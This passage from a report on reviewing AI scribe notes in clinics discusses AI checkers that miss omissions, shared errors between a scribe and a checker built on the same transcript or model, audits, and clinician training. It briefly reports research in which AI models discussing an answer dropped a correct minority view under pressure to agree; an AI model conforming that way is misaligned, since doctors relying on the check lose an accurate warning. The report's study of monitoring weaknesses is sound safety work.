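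| Correct flags per day | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| False alarms per day | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Either version would leave the doctor with two or three unflagged omissions a day. The cheaper version finds more omissions, but it only gives the note a low score, so she has to reread the note to find what is missing. A message that the note omits a penicillin allergy would take seconds to check.

Both versions did better on critical omissions, flagging 39.7% and 58.9% of them. But when a fact was missing from one section and present in another, the single instruction caught only 4 of 57 omissions and the separate steps caught none. This could matter if a note mentioned an allergy in the patient's history but left it out of the allergy list, where a prescribing doctor would look.

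The estimate of expected flags is also optimistic, because the test notes were cleaner than notes from real products. When Fox and colleagues applied the single instruction to notes from commercial scribes, 44% of the notes with no verified error fell below the threshold for a flag. A health service would have to reset the threshold using its own notes, and reset it again if an update changed how the scribe writes.

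### Why a second AI can miss the same error

A check is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those in the work it checks, but an AI checker can make the same mistakes as an AI scribe.

An AI scribe and an AI checker may share the same faulty input. If the speech recognition software turns "I do not have chest pain" into "I do have chest pain", the scribe will write the wrong answer and a checker with the same transcript will confirm it. A better language model might flag that the answer doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, but only the audio or the people in the room could confirm what the patient said. A second transcript from different speech recognition software would help more than another model reading the first transcript.

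The model that checks a note may also be the one that wrote it. In Chung and colleagues' study, the same model wrote the AI summaries and judged them, with different instructions for each task. If a model gets an abbreviation wrong when writing a note, it may make the same mistake when checking it.

Using a different company's model removes some shared weaknesses, but not all. Fox and colleagues mainly used a GPT model as the judge and repeated two of their eight tests with a Gemini model. Gemini was better than the GPT model at finding omissions in single notes. But like the GPT model, it did much better with added or altered facts than with omissions, scoring 95% to 96% on pairs with added or altered facts and 55% to 68% on pairs with omissions. Models from different companies may share this weakness because most process text by relating words to other words, and a missing fact leaves no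 words to relate.

Having several models discuss the answer could also backfire. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which pressure to agree led groups of AI models to drop a correct minority view. It would be safer to have each model answer separately and to show the doctor where they disagree.

Clinicians have different weaknesses from AI checkers, which is a good reason to keep them in the process. In the patient-message simulation, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most of both. An AI checker could look for wrong doses and unsupported statements while the doctor focuses on whether the note includes what was important in the visit. This division of labour would fail if the doctor assumed that an unflagged note was complete.

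### Watching for doctors who stop editing

A health service can monitor how many notes each doctor signs without changes and look into any sudden rise. Taylor and colleagues also recommend tracking heavily edited notes, since a rise in those could mean the scribe has got worse.

Comparing a doctor's editing with her own past editing makes more sense than comparing it with her colleagues', because editing varies so much between doctors and specialties. In the same pilot, the median note had 8.3% of its words changed in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine. If a doctor normally leaves 15% of her notes unedited, a rise to 30% over 100 notes would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

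Doctors spend no time on this monitoring, because the software already records their edits. But if managers set a target for edits, doctors could meet it by changing a comma in every note. The figures are more useful as a reason to look at a sample of notes.

### Auditing notes against recordings

To find out what a doctor misses, an auditor has to compare the signed note with the scribe's draft and the recording. The service would need the patient's consent to keep the recording for this purpose.

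A clinician's own note cannot reliably replace the recording. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with their transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Many of these were omissions, and a strict reviewer will find more omissions than a doctor would consider important. But an audit that treated such notes as correct would attribute some clinician errors to the AI scribe.

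The audit also needs a fixed written standard, because the reviewer's instructions can change the measured error rate several-fold. Without one, a practice could blame the scribe for a higher error rate that came from a stricter auditor. In the same research, two AI models that graded the importance of details without a written guide barely agreed, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate comparison, two models with a guide scored 0.66.

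Small audits give only a rough estimate of how many errors doctors miss. If 31% of drafts have an error, a sample of 50 would include about 16 faulty ones. If the audit found that doctors had missed half of those errors, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 25% to 75%. At half an hour per note, the audit would take 25 hours. A single practice could use a sample like this to find examples for discussion, but many practices would need to combine their results to measure the miss rate properly.

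Part of the checking can be automated. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts that a hospital summary should include, and several AI models voted on whether the summary included each one. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at least as well as a single expert did. A health service could prepare such lists for a set of test consultations and repeat the check after every update to the scribe. This would measure the scribe's omissions, but not how well doctors review its notes.

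### Training and time to review

Training clinicians on the errors AI typically makes should help them know where to look. Training alone probably won't be enough, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

Practice with feedback may be more useful than another lecture. A doctor who overlooks an error in a real note usually never finds out, so she has little chance to learn from it. In a training session, she could review a few drafts with planted errors, then see which ones she missed. Examples from the clinic's own audits would keep the exercise up to date. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also advises clinicians to note a scribe's good and bad results and discuss them with colleagues. This takes little effort and could show that a mistake one doctor thought was isolated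 is part of a pattern.

These measures only help if the doctor has time to read the note. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said that editing and proofreading sometimes cancelled out the time the scribe had saved. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care recommends reviewing each note at the end of the consultation if possible, while the doctor still remembers the consultation clearly. Even two minutes of review after each of 26 consultations would take 52 minutes, about as long as three and a half 15-minute appointments.

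Health services will probably be tempted to use the time scribes save to book more patients rather than to review the output. The researchers in the Stanford pilot warn that the reduction in burnout could disappear if hospitals press clinicians to see more patients. That pressure would also leave less time to catch errors. A service that wants reliable review has to schedule time for it and accept a smaller gain from the scribe.

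### Asking the patient

Patients were also in the room and know some of the facts better than the doctor, so they are well placed to notice a wrong allergy, a medicine they have never taken, or an omitted family history of heart attack. Several of the patients who wrote to Healthwatch had caught mistakes this way.

Many patients never read their notes online, and those who do usually read them after the doctor has signed them, when an error may already have reached another clinic. Medical language also makes some mistakes hard to recognise. The man with chest tightness might read "Stable angina" and assume his GP had made the diagnosis but forgotten to tell him. Online access can also be dangerous for some patients, such as those whose abusive partners read their messages.

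A short read-back during the visit avoids some of these problems. The GP could say, "You have no allergies, you take no regular medicines, and your father had a heart attack at 52. Have I got that right?" This takes perhaps 20 seconds, and the patient can correct her before the scribe finishes the draft. It also gives the scribe a clear recording of the facts that matter most. If the draft still omits the father's heart attack, the GP is more likely to notice because she said it aloud a few minutes earlier.

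The practice needs a simple way for patients to report errors they find later, and someone responsible for correcting the record. That person should also check whether each error has spread to letters or other notes, and add it to the examples the practice uses for training.
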